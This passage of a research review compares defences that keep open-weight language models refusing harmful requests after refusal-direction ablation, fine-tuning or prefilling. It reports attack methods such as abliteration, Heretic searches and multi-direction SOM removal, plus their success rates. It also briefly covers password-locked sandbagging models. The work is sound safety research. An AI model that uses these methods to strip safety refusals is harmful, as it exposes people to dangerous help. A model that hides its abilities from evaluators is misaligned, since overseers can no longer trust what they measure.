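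| Measure | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B with AMRA | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 9B with AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before ablation | 10.03 | 10.24 | 7.12 | 7.20 |
| Refusal score after ablation | 5.69 | 7.85 | −16.01 | −1.31 |
| MMLU | 69.1 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 68.8 | 56.2 | 33.6 |

On Llama, AMRA recovered about half of the refusal score that ablation had removed, with little damage to the model. On Gemma it recovered more, but the score after ablation was still negative, and the model lost over a third of its accuracy in school mathematics. Truong attributes the damage to the settings for Gemma, which replaced four directions per matrix instead of one. These results don't show how many harmful requests the attacked models would answer, because the refusal score isn't a refusal rate.

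### Decoys

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal where it is and add a much larger false one. Their method, DDO, takes over a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each one reads the component a along the refusal direction and writes a vector perpendicular to that direction, with size

s × β × a² × σ(βa)

Here s and β are constants and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With both constants set to 1, increasing the refusal component a sixfold, from 0.5 to 3, makes the decoy 55 times as large, from about 0.16 to 8.6. Harmful prompts therefore get much larger decoys than harmless ones, so the difference of means points mostly in the decoy's direction.

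Muhamed and colleagues prove that a strong enough decoy limits how closely the attacker's direction can align with refusal, but this doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Suppose the averages differ by (7, 0), with refusal in the first entry, and the decoy changes this to (7, 24). The estimated direction becomes (0.28, 0.96). Removing it from an activation of (7, 0) leaves about (6.45, −1.88), which is still mostly refusal. But removing it from (7, 24) leaves (0, 0), because that activation lies entirely along the estimated direction.

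That may be why decoys in random perpendicular directions reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. DDO therefore simulates the attack while it optimises the decoys. It measures the direction, removes it, and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. Other losses preserve refusals and ordinary answers. Another loss makes the first word of a refusal more likely than the first word of a compliant answer, because otherwise the model could begin with "Sure" and refuse halfway through the sentence. The optimised decoys reduced the attack success rate to 1.8%.

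One run of the method takes about two minutes on a single GPU and leaves most of the original weights unchanged. It reduced the success rate of ordinary ablation to below 10% in six model families. On Llama-3, MMLU fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. An extra edit to reduce over-refusal raised compliance to 99.2%.

The decoys were less effective against more persistent attacks. Heretic, a public tool that tries many versions of abliteration and keeps the best, succeeded 18.0% of the time against DDO, compared with 88.7% against the original model. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeatedly measures and removes the refusal direction, up to eight times. The attacker's best success rate over those rounds was 65%, even against a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys. The trained defences weren't much better in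 the same test, with attack success rates ranging from 58% for RepBend to 75% for circuit breakers.

Adding decoys can weaken the defense against attacks that remove a single direction. If the total strength is fixed and spread evenly over k directions, each gets 1/√k of it, so four decoys are each half as strong as one. In a test with one to four groups of decoys, the success rate of these attacks rose from 10% to 27%, although attacks that remove many directions became less successful.

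### Disguising one layer and repairing the next

*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds small adapters to two consecutive layers. The first, the "bait", partly cancels the refusal signal between the layers, where the attacker measures activations. It also writes a side signal, perpendicular to the refusal direction, which the second, "recovery" adapter can use to restore the original state. For example, if the first number is the refusal signal and the third is the side signal, the bait might change (3, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 2), and the recovery adapter might return it to close to (3, 1, 0).

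Training the bait lowers a ratio similar to INSEP's separability score, except that it divides by the spread in every direction rather than one. Training the recovery adapter reduces the distance between the repaired activations and the originals. Each loss updates only its own adapter, because otherwise the easiest way to restore the activations would be to remove the bait. Gao and colleagues train the odd-numbered bait layers first and then the even-numbered ones, or the reverse, to cover a continuous band of middle and later layers.

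The tests used 200-trial Heretic searches on two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models. An edit counted only if it changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of at most 0.10. The lowest refusal rate Heretic reached averaged 16.25% for the original models and 71.75% for the defended ones. No score on the two measures of general ability fell by more than 0.3 points, except the smallest model's score for following instructions, which fell by 3.9 points.

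How well the defence works depends on how much damage to the model the attacker will accept. With a damage limit of 1.0, the defended models' average refusal rate fell to 54%, and Qwen3 8B refused only 33% of harmful requests. With a stricter limit of 0.05, the defence made Qwen3 4B easier to attack, lowering its refusal rate under attack from 97% to 78%.

### Attackers who don't need the averages

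Anyone who has the original weights can abliterate those instead of the protected ones. Truong and Muhamed and colleagues both say their methods assume the attacker doesn't have the original weights. Such defences could protect a new model if they are applied before its release, but they can do little for models whose unprotected weights are already public.

Spoiling the difference-of-means estimate also doesn't obviously protect a model against other ways of finding a direction. Gao and colleagues tested only Heretic's default estimate and acknowledge that more robust estimates might work better. Brugere and colleagues measured the direction again in their defended models but didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, for example with a search like Chen and colleagues'.

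Nonlinear estimates may also get around these defenses. In INSEP models, nonlinear classifiers can still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Brugere and colleagues know of no attack that turns such a classifier into a permanent edit of the weights, but they expect one eventually. Truong lists nonlinear probes and repeated searches as untested threats to AMRA.

An attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't need to measure the refusal direction. The DDO and Bait-and-Recover experiments exclude fine-tuning, and Truong tested only abliteration. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark but ran a short test on Llama-3.2 1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the INSEP model had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model.

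## What changes inside a hardened model?

A hardened model may keep refusing after an attack on its activations for at least three reasons, and each would leave it with different weaknesses. The refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

The model may have developed redundancy, with several internal signals that can each produce a refusal. If so, ablating one direction should reduce refusals only a little, ablating several together should reduce them much more, and the difference between harmful and harmless activations should spread over more directions than before hardening. ReFAT and DeepRefusal seem likely to produce redundancy because they train the model to refuse with the main signal removed.

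Alternatively, later layers may move the perturbed activation back towards where it would have been. A small change at one layer should then fade as the activation passes through the network, but a large change, or one that the attacker repeats at every layer, could still work.

Training may also have relocated the harmful states, so that an attacker who suppresses refusal no longer reaches the states from which the original model wrote harmful answers. The attack should then produce nonsense instead of competent help. RR is designed to relocate these states. The changes it causes in the direction and length of activations fit this explanation, as does the gibberish.

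These explanations don't exclude one another, and different training methods may work in different ways.

### LAT made refusal more concentrated in Llama-2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of the chat model Llama-2 7B: the original, one trained with perturbations of the token embeddings, and one trained with Casper and colleagues' LAT, which perturbs layer 4. Abbas and colleagues expected LAT's perturbations to disperse the refusal signal.

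They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences. SVD finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the differences' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the largest share of what remains, and so on. The first component's share is 1 divided by the stable rank, Labunets' measure of spread, so a larger share means a more concentrated encoding.

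They also ablated each model's difference of means from layer 14 at every layer and token position while the model answered 520 harmful requests. They tried some directions on other models to separate the strength of the model from the strength of the attack. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Share of first component | Share of second component | Refusals after ablating its own direction | Refusals after ablating the original model's direction | Refusals after ablating the LAT model's direction |
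|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

LAT made the encoding of refusal more concentrated. The shares of the first two components both grew, and together they account for about 74% of the total, compared with 54% in the original model. Because the second component is now large, the encoding occupies a plane more than a line.

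The LAT model's direction was the strongest attack on all three models. Against the original model, it left about half as many refusals as the original's own direction did. A hardened model could therefore help someone attack related unhardened models, if they have both.

When both models were attacked with the same direction, however, the LAT model refused more often than the original, by 5 to 6 percentage points. The gain is modest, and with 520 requests the smaller of the two differences is barely distinguishable from chance. Abbas and colleagues emphasise that the LAT model did worse than the original when each was attacked with its own direction (it refused 16.9% of requests, against 20.4%). That difference could easily be chance, and it compares a stronger attack on the LAT model with a weaker attack on the original. I think LAT made the model slightly harder to attack but also made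 its refusal direction easier to estimate well.

These results are evidence against redundancy as an explanation of LAT's effect. The larger the first component's share, the fewer refusals survived ablation of the model's own direction, as one would expect from Labunets' work on stable rank. But Abbas and colleagues tested only three versions of one model, and they used LAT at a single layer, without the specific harmful targets that Sheshadri and colleagues later added. The components also capture every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, including style and topic as well as refusal. Abbas and colleagues did not ablate both of LAT's main components together, a test that would have shown whether the second one also supports refusal.

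To check whether LAT had moved refusal to a different depth, they repeated the attack with directions from other layers. The direction from layer 14 remained the most effective in all three models. Ablation at layers 2 to 4 often made the LAT model produce invalid answers, and they could only partly explain why.

### Backups and corrections in ordinary models

SVD on unperturbed activations can't detect a backup that only becomes active when something else fails. Later parts of a model can act as such a backup by compensating for an ablated earlier part. Researchers call this self-repair, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that observed it in attention layers.

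There is evidence of something similar for refusal. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Setting a feature to zero shows what it contributes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that that study found "hydra" features for refusal, which stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. A hardened model might have more or stronger hydra features without any visible change in its ordinary activations.

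Patrawala and colleagues found that layers also correct one another in unperturbed models. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, consecutive layers' contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For example, if one layer adds (10, 0), the next might add (−2, 9.8), which cancels a fifth of the first contribution and adds a component in a new direction. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

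Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction is selective. The next layer cancels a change almost completely in one set of directions and reinforces it in a smaller set. The researchers suggest that cancellation helps explain why steering often needs very large vectors. Intermediate versions of the OLMo models show that the pattern emerged during pretraining, before any safety training. Correction can therefore explain why a hardened model resists better than an ordinary one only if hardening strengthens the correction or extends it to the directions that matter for refusal.

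Ordinary models may correct perturbations along those directions least. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer, keeping their length constant, and measured how much the activations changed near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect in all six models they tested. The models were more sensitive to directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two such directions.

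They modelled the response as depending on a weighted sum of |fᵢ·v|ᵖ, where v is the perturbation, the fᵢ are concept directions and each term has its own weight. If the weights are equal and p is 2, only the perturbation's overall size matters, not how it is divided among the directions. For concept directions, p was about 2.3. With equal weights, a perturbation split evenly over k directions must then be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large to have the same effect, which is about 5% larger for two directions and 57% larger for a thousand. A random perturbation is spread over many directions, so it should fade more than one aimed at a single concept.

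The difference-of-means refusal direction comes from the same kind of prompt comparison as these concept directions. If it behaves like them, an ordinary model's error correction gives it relatively little protection. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't list refusal among their concepts.

### Why small changes fade and larger ones persist

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, offer a geometric account of this correction. They start from an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, with length 1, and trace a circle:

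γ(θ) = ‖x‖(u sin θ + x̂ cos θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1. Setting θ = 0 gives the original activation, and θ = 90° gives a vector along u. The researchers pass the whole circle through several layers and measure how fast the output moves as θ changes. The layers squeeze nearby activations together where the output moves slowly and pull them apart where it moves quickly. A basin is a slow region surrounded by fast ones. Activations inside it become more alike as they pass through the layers, so the effect of a small perturbation shrinks.

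Activations from real text were in basins of this kind. On a circle through two such activations, a fast region usually formed a barrier between them. Artificial activations with similar statistics tended to share one basin. In every model tested, barrier height alone ranked a real pair above an artificial one at least 93.8% of the time. Artificial activations shrank at many layers, while real ones usually grew. After more layers, the artificial ones began to grow at nearly the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the model moving them back into the region that real activations occupy.

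A toy example shows why the size of a perturbation matters. Suppose a model has a refusal basin centred on 1 and a compliance basin centred on −1, and each layer halves an activation's distance to the nearer centre. A perturbation of −0.8 moves a refusing activation from 1 to 0.2. The next three layers move it to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which almost undoes the perturbation. A perturbation of −1.2 instead moves the activation from 1 to −0.2. This is past the boundary at 0, so the same layers move it towards compliance, to −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9.

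In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction, one containing the activations of compliant answers and the other those of refusals. When they moved only the activation of the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations of most later tokens were also in that basin. This is a case study of a few responses, so it doesn't show how reliably moving one token's activation causes a refusal.

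In their larger experiment, they steered the model from English to Chinese. For each activation, they chose the steering strength that would move it to the bottom of the next basin. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the model chose a Chinese token 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text, the improvement was only about one percentage point. The location of the basins therefore helps predict how steering works, but the gain over an ordinary well-tuned vector is small.

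These experiments used four ordinary models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. LAT might widen the refusal basin, so that it takes a larger perturbation to leave it, and circuit breakers might remove the basin from which a model gives harmful answers. Nobody has shown either, although researchers could test both by using the same circles on the published hardened models. If LAT widens the refusal basin, a developer who wants fewer refusals would also need a larger perturbation, as an attacker would.

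Basins also seem to explain resistance to a change at one layer better than they explain resistance to abliteration. In the toy example, ablation would set the activation to 0 after every layer, so corrections could not accumulate across layers. A model that still refuses under full ablation must be using information outside the ablated direction, which is the redundancy explanation.

### How many directions carry refusal?

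Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal has several directions. They searched for these directions with gradients instead of averaging activations. Ablating a candidate direction had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones nearly unchanged, and adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests. Ablating the resulting directions worked about as well as ablating the difference-of-means direction and lowered TruthfulQA scores less.

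They then searched for cones of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of its basis vectors in which no weight is negative, so the cone with basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. Directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable, especially in small models.

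Refusal directions at right angles aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, the component along the difference of means also shrank in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that could each be ablated without changing how strongly the others appeared in the activations at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together raised the attack success rate, and ablating four or more raised it above the rate from ablating the difference of means. Adversarial suffixes, which change only the prompt, could also suppress one of these directions and succeeded 36% of the time.

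*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests the model is unable to fulfil, and of questions with missing information. The directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. The paper attributes this to a small core of features that all the categories share.

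Ablation gave a different result. On a test that pooled the categories, ablating a direction estimated from a single category removed between 0% and 73.5% of refusals, depending on the model and category. Ablating one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. Since this is also a single direction, the choice of prompts seems to matter more here than the number of directions. The paper also reports that ablating the safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where ablating the same direction removed at most 14.1% of refusals even though more than half the categories concern safety or content policy.

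Wang and colleagues define the dimensionality of refusal as the smallest number of directions that reliably induces and suppresses it, after which adding more directions helps little. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions. One was enough for safety refusals, and different ways of estimating it gave different directions that worked about equally well. When they told the models to refuse every request, even five directions didn't give reliable control. Ablation had little effect on Llama and made Qwen's output incoherent. Ablating the safety directions also did little to suppress these general refusals.

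The disagreement about safety refusals is partly about what to count. An attack on one direction can succeed even if attacks on many others would too. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 5, and a harmful prompt gives each signal a value of 4. Removing either signal leaves a total of 4, so the model complies. This model has two refusal directions, but neither is a backup for the other. If the model instead refused whenever either signal exceeded 3, an attacker would have to remove both.

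Finding many directions that each suppress refusal when removed suggests that a model has many weak points, not redundancy. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several directions together succeeds, which suggests that real models fall somewhere between having separate weak points and having redundant signals. A defence built around one direction could make the model rely on a second signal that is just as easy to remove. ReFAT reduces this risk by re-estimating the direction every few steps, but it still removes only one direction at each layer, so it never directly trains a model to keep refusing when two are removed.

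## Do the defences hold when others attack the activations?

Most published results for these defences come from their designers, who also chose the attacks. Tests by outsiders are usually less favourable. The earliest came about a month after the circuit-breaker paper.

### A stronger attack on circuit breakers

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the input-embedding attack that Zou and colleagues had run on their models trained with representation rerouting (RR). The original success rates looked suspiciously low, because in other fields an attacker who can change continuous inputs without limit should always succeed.

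Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimiser and the starting point of the search. They then used the attack to generate 20 responses to each request and counted the attack on that request as successful if any response was harmful. They did no further tuning. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version of the attack | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
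| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100 | 100 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original result. Allowing 20 responses raises the rate even if the attack is no better. If each response independently had a 15.7% chance of being harmful, at least one of 20 would be harmful 97% of the time. Responses from one search aren't actually independent. Still, anyone running an open-weight model can generate 20 responses and keep the most harmful, so the last row is the relevant one for such models.

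HarmBench's classifier graded the responses, and Simko and colleagues later suspected that it judged answers by their opening words. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 random responses by hand and found one that the classifier had wrongly called harmful. They also found three mistakes among 20 responses it had called harmless. So the classifier probably didn't inflate the result much.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three ordinary models, so circuit breakers made no measurable difference to its success rate. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for a proprietary model and recommend it mainly as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

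RR did much better against edits that stay the same for every input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on models that use some ability only when given a password, a stand-in for a model that hides its abilities from evaluators. A fixed internal edit called a graft recovered 99% of the locked ability. When the researchers added RR to the lock, the same edit recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than with no edit. Even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The researchers think this is because RR acts on every forward pass, so it disrupts again whatever an earlier edit has repaired. They claim this only for the fixed edits they tried and note that embedding attacks optimised for each input do break circuit breakers.

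### Altering the model as a safety test

Testing a model only with prompts doesn't show how it would behave if someone edited it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes tampering with important models before deployment to assess their risks. In Brugere and colleagues' summary, such attacks give conservative estimates of the worst a model could be made to do. Che and colleagues report that even defences designed to resist tampering "can be easily undone", and they released 64 models for others to study.

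A defence against one kind of tampering may do little against another. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this on defences against harmful fine-tuning. One, TAR, simulates a fine-tuning attack during training and rewards the model for refusing afterwards. Another, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Neither method trains the model to refuse after someone removes its refusal direction. Attackers don't need to teach the model anything harmful, because it already has the knowledge from pretraining.

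In their broadest comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration succeeded on 79% to 98% of requests to models with these defences, compared with 99% for the undefended model. TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks the most, from 76.6% to 50.4%, but abliteration still succeeded on 83% of requests to the TAR model.

The size of TAR's protection is uncertain. On the same base model and benchmark, but with a different judge, abliteration succeeded 26% of the time against TAR and 73% against SEAM. On another benchmark, HarmBench, Kuo and colleagues report 33% against TAR in one table and 77% in another for what appears to be the same attack. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, so some of its apparent resistance may come from the model being less capable.

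In these rates, a request counts as broken if any of up to 96 combinations of layer and strength worked. That rule could overstate how well a single edit works, so Kuo and colleagues also tested attacks that were allowed fewer combinations. Against SEAM on the BeaverTails benchmark, one combination picked at random succeeded 4% of the time, one picked by its results on separate prompts succeeded 58% of the time, and the full search succeeded 73% of the time. An attacker therefore gets most of the benefit from choosing the layer well, which requires only some test prompts.

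Kuo and colleagues' own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), abliterates the model during training at the layer where this most damages its safety. ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% in the broad comparison but did not protect against fine-tuning.

### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

Brugere and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in the paper that introduced INSEP, their method for making harmful and harmless activations overlap. They compared INSEP with RR, LAT, ReFAT, AMRA, ART and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning. This is an outside test of those six defences, but not of INSEP. The researchers trained every defence three times on each of eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

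Four of the attacks edit the weights. Standard ablation removes the difference-of-means direction. Affine concept editing (ACE) removes the same direction but adds an offset based on harmless prompts. Self-organising-map (SOM) ablation fits a grid of points to the harmful activations and removes several directions. For these three, the attacker tries different layers and keeps the one that best removes refusal without changing answers to harmless prompts too much. The fourth, Heretic, searches over layers, strengths and numbers of directions. The fifth attack, prefilling, does not edit the weights.

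Brugere and colleagues combined the StrongReject harm score, which runs from 0 to 1, with three measures of how usable the model still was, and with its MMLU score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / undefended MMLU)

Harm is the average over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that try to answer the request. Taking the smallest of the three usability measures prevents fluent writing from making up for refusing everything.

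With LAT, Llama-3.2-1B had an average harm of 0.003, the lowest of any defence on that model. But it refused 86% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. These losses brought its composite down to 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66, or about 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the undefended model.

The next table gives the results on Qwen2.5-7B. All columns except the last are harm scores, so lower is better. A higher composite is better.

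| Defence | Standard ablation | ACE | SOM | Heretic | Prefilling | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| RR | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| LAT | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
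| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Averages over the eight models (seven for AMRA, which didn't fit Phi-4's architecture) look somewhat better for RR. The last column replaces average harm with the harm from the most effective attack on each model, which is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve.

| Defence | Harm after standard ablation | Harm, all attacks | Composite | Composite, worst attack |
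|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| RR | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| LAT | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Booster | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| ART | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| AMRA | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Prefilling almost never worked against LAT, with an average harm of 0.003 compared with 0.34 for the undefended models, but standard ablation worked about as well against LAT as against no defence. Excluding the broken Llama-3.2-1B raises LAT's average harm after ablation to 0.50 and leaves the undefended average at 0.46. Yu and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues, each working with different models, had also found that LAT did little against ablation.

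In Brugere and colleagues' benchmark, ReFAT did worse than no defence, although in Yu and colleagues' own tests it had cut the success of ablation on Llama-3 8B by four-fifths. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from the paper because no code was public. Their version also made the models more vulnerable to prefilling, which doesn't use a refusal direction, so some part of the fine-tuning probably weakened refusal in general. Yi and colleagues' reimplementation, however, had reduced the success of several prompt attacks on Llama-3 8B. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that ReFAT is hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence that its idea fails.

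INSEP ranked first on average by a wide margin, in a comparison designed by its own developers. They had trained it to resist prefilling, and ART was the only other defence with comparable training. This advantage doesn't explain the result, since INSEP still averaged 0.79 with prefilling excluded, compared with 0.54 for ART. The attackers also estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data. INSEP's results were much less convincing on Mistral-7B, with harm scores between 0.23 and 0.37.

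A bigger concern is that the rivals mostly ran at their published default settings. To test how much this mattered, Brugere and colleagues searched 100 settings for each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The best RR model reached a composite score of 0.76, up from 0.46. AMRA's best reached 0.74, ART's 0.73 and ReFAT's 0.40. INSEP's best reached 0.95, though its other two leading candidates scored below its default of 0.86. Tuning the rivals therefore closed more than half of their gap to the default INSEP. The search excluded LAT and Booster because of training problems, and each result comes from a single training run.

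### Broken models that look safe

A model that can no longer write useful text will have a low harm score. On six of the eight models, at least one rival method had lower harm than INSEP, and Brugere and colleagues attribute every such case to damage to the model. For example, AMRA reduced harm on Gemma-2-2B to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's responses addressed the request. With RR, Mistral-7B had a harm score of 0.011, but only 62% of its responses were coherent, and it refused about a quarter of harmless requests.

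Tests of knowledge can miss this damage. The broken Mistral still scored 60.9% on MMLU, compared with 64.2% for the original, because picking one of four answers doesn't require the model to write anything. RR on OLMo-2-13B lost less than one point on MMLU even though a third of its responses were incoherent. A fall in MMLU is still a useful warning. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for altered models, reports that when scores on a harder version of MMLU fell by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics and other skills usually fell by as much.

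Some damage is less obvious than gibberish. With ART, Llama-3.2-1B often replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking but was happy to help. Brugere and colleagues counted 163 of these evasions in its answers to 500 harmful prompts. They followed up on each one by asking the model to continue or repeating the request, and never got a harmful answer. The evasions do protect against misuse, but the same model also evaded many harmless questions, so this kind of safety doesn't help anyone use it.

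Circuit breakers make scoring harder still because gibberish is the intended response to a harmful request that gets past refusal, and counts as damage only when the request is harmless. Scoring can also err in the opposite direction and overstate how well an attack worked. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* describes a graft that recovered 97% of a published circuit-broken model's hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but the model's written answers scored only 0.45 for coherence. When the graft recovered the same share from an ordinary password-locked model, coherence was close to 1.

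Simple counts of refusal phrases have similar problems. When Brugere and colleagues compared such a count with a language-model judge, the two agreed on 88% of INSEP's responses but only 65% of ART's. The judge was not always more accurate than the count, and it labelled 37 harmful answers from the INSEP model as refusals. These mistakes don't directly affect INSEP's low harm scores, because the judge measured usability and a separate classifier scored harm.

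### Why representation rerouting did so much worse than in its own paper

RR stopped most prefilling attacks and most attacks on the activations in Zou and colleagues' own tests, but it did not protect Qwen2.5-7B against any of the attacks in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark. At least three differences between the two studies contribute to this discrepancy.

At the default settings, RR's training barely changed half of the models and failed to install a working circuit breaker in them. On Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, harm after RR was close to the undefended level under nearly every attack. This includes prefilling, where harm on Qwen3-14B was 0.475 both with and without RR. Prefilling involves no choice of layer or direction, so an attacker's better choice of either can't explain the result. These models' ordinary performance hardly changed either.

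Those settings come from work on Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, and they may not suit other models. They target layers 10 and 20 for rerouting, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so it has no layer 20. The default LAT settings include layers 24 and 30, which it also lacks, and this may help explain LAT's collapse on the same model. Nobody has tested either explanation. The benchmark includes neither Llama-3 8B nor the version of Mistral that Zou and colleagues used, so it doesn't show whether their original models would have resisted its attacks.

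With tuning, RR resists most of these attacks better than its default settings suggested, but it still fails against standard ablation. The best tuned RR model on Qwen2.5-7B had harm scores of at most 0.03 under ACE, SOM, Heretic and prefilling, but 0.82 under standard ablation, slightly higher than the undefended model. If the composite score used this worst attack instead of the average, the tuned model would fall from 0.76 to about 0.16, below the undefended model's 0.19. The search measured harm only under ACE and prefilling, so it did not select for resistance to standard ablation. A search that did might have found a better RR model. The other two RR models in the search's top three were almost the same as the undefended one, which suggests that good settings are rare.

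Brugere and colleagues also let the attacker choose the layer from which to estimate the direction, whereas Zou and colleagues had used one fixed attack on the activations and no ablation. On Llama-3.2-1B, where RR did have an effect, the most harmful of these attacks gave a harm score of 0.29, compared with 0.83 without a defence. When the attacker could also choose among the last five token positions, harm against RR rose to 0.78, close to the undefended model's 0.80. On this model at least, most of RR's apparent resistance to weight edits depended on where the attacker measured the direction.

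The last difference is scoring. RR was the best defence on Mistral-7B when judged by harm alone, and its composite score of 0.58 reflects the damage it did to the model. Zou and colleagues' version of Mistral kept nearly all of its conversational ability, so RR can work on a Mistral model without seriously damaging it.

We can't tell how much each difference contributed without running the new attacks on Zou and colleagues' published models, then changing the settings and the scoring one at a time.

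### Removing several directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) developed the SOM attack in *SOM Directions Are Better Than One*. According to Brugere and colleagues, RR withstood the removal of a single standard direction but broke when SOM removed several. This fits the idea that refusal in a hardened model may depend on more than one direction.

The tuned RR model on Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, with a harm score of 0.03 under SOM and 0.82 when the attacker removed a single direction. But SOM scored only 0.20 on that model with no defence in place, so the low score under RR is little evidence that RR works. Piras and colleagues had reported that their attack, SOM, beats single-direction ablation. The mismatch suggests that attacks can be as hard to carry over to new models as defences, and that a defence may survive someone else's version of an attack only because that version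 is weak.

No attack was strongest against every defence. Heretic was the strongest on all eight undefended models and against most of the rival defences. Against INSEP, SOM was the strongest on four of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues expected something like this, because Heretic's search starts from the difference of means that INSEP is designed to disrupt, while SOM removes local directions that INSEP's training does not affect. Even so, SOM's average harm against INSEP was only 0.11.

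### Are newer models harder to abliterate?

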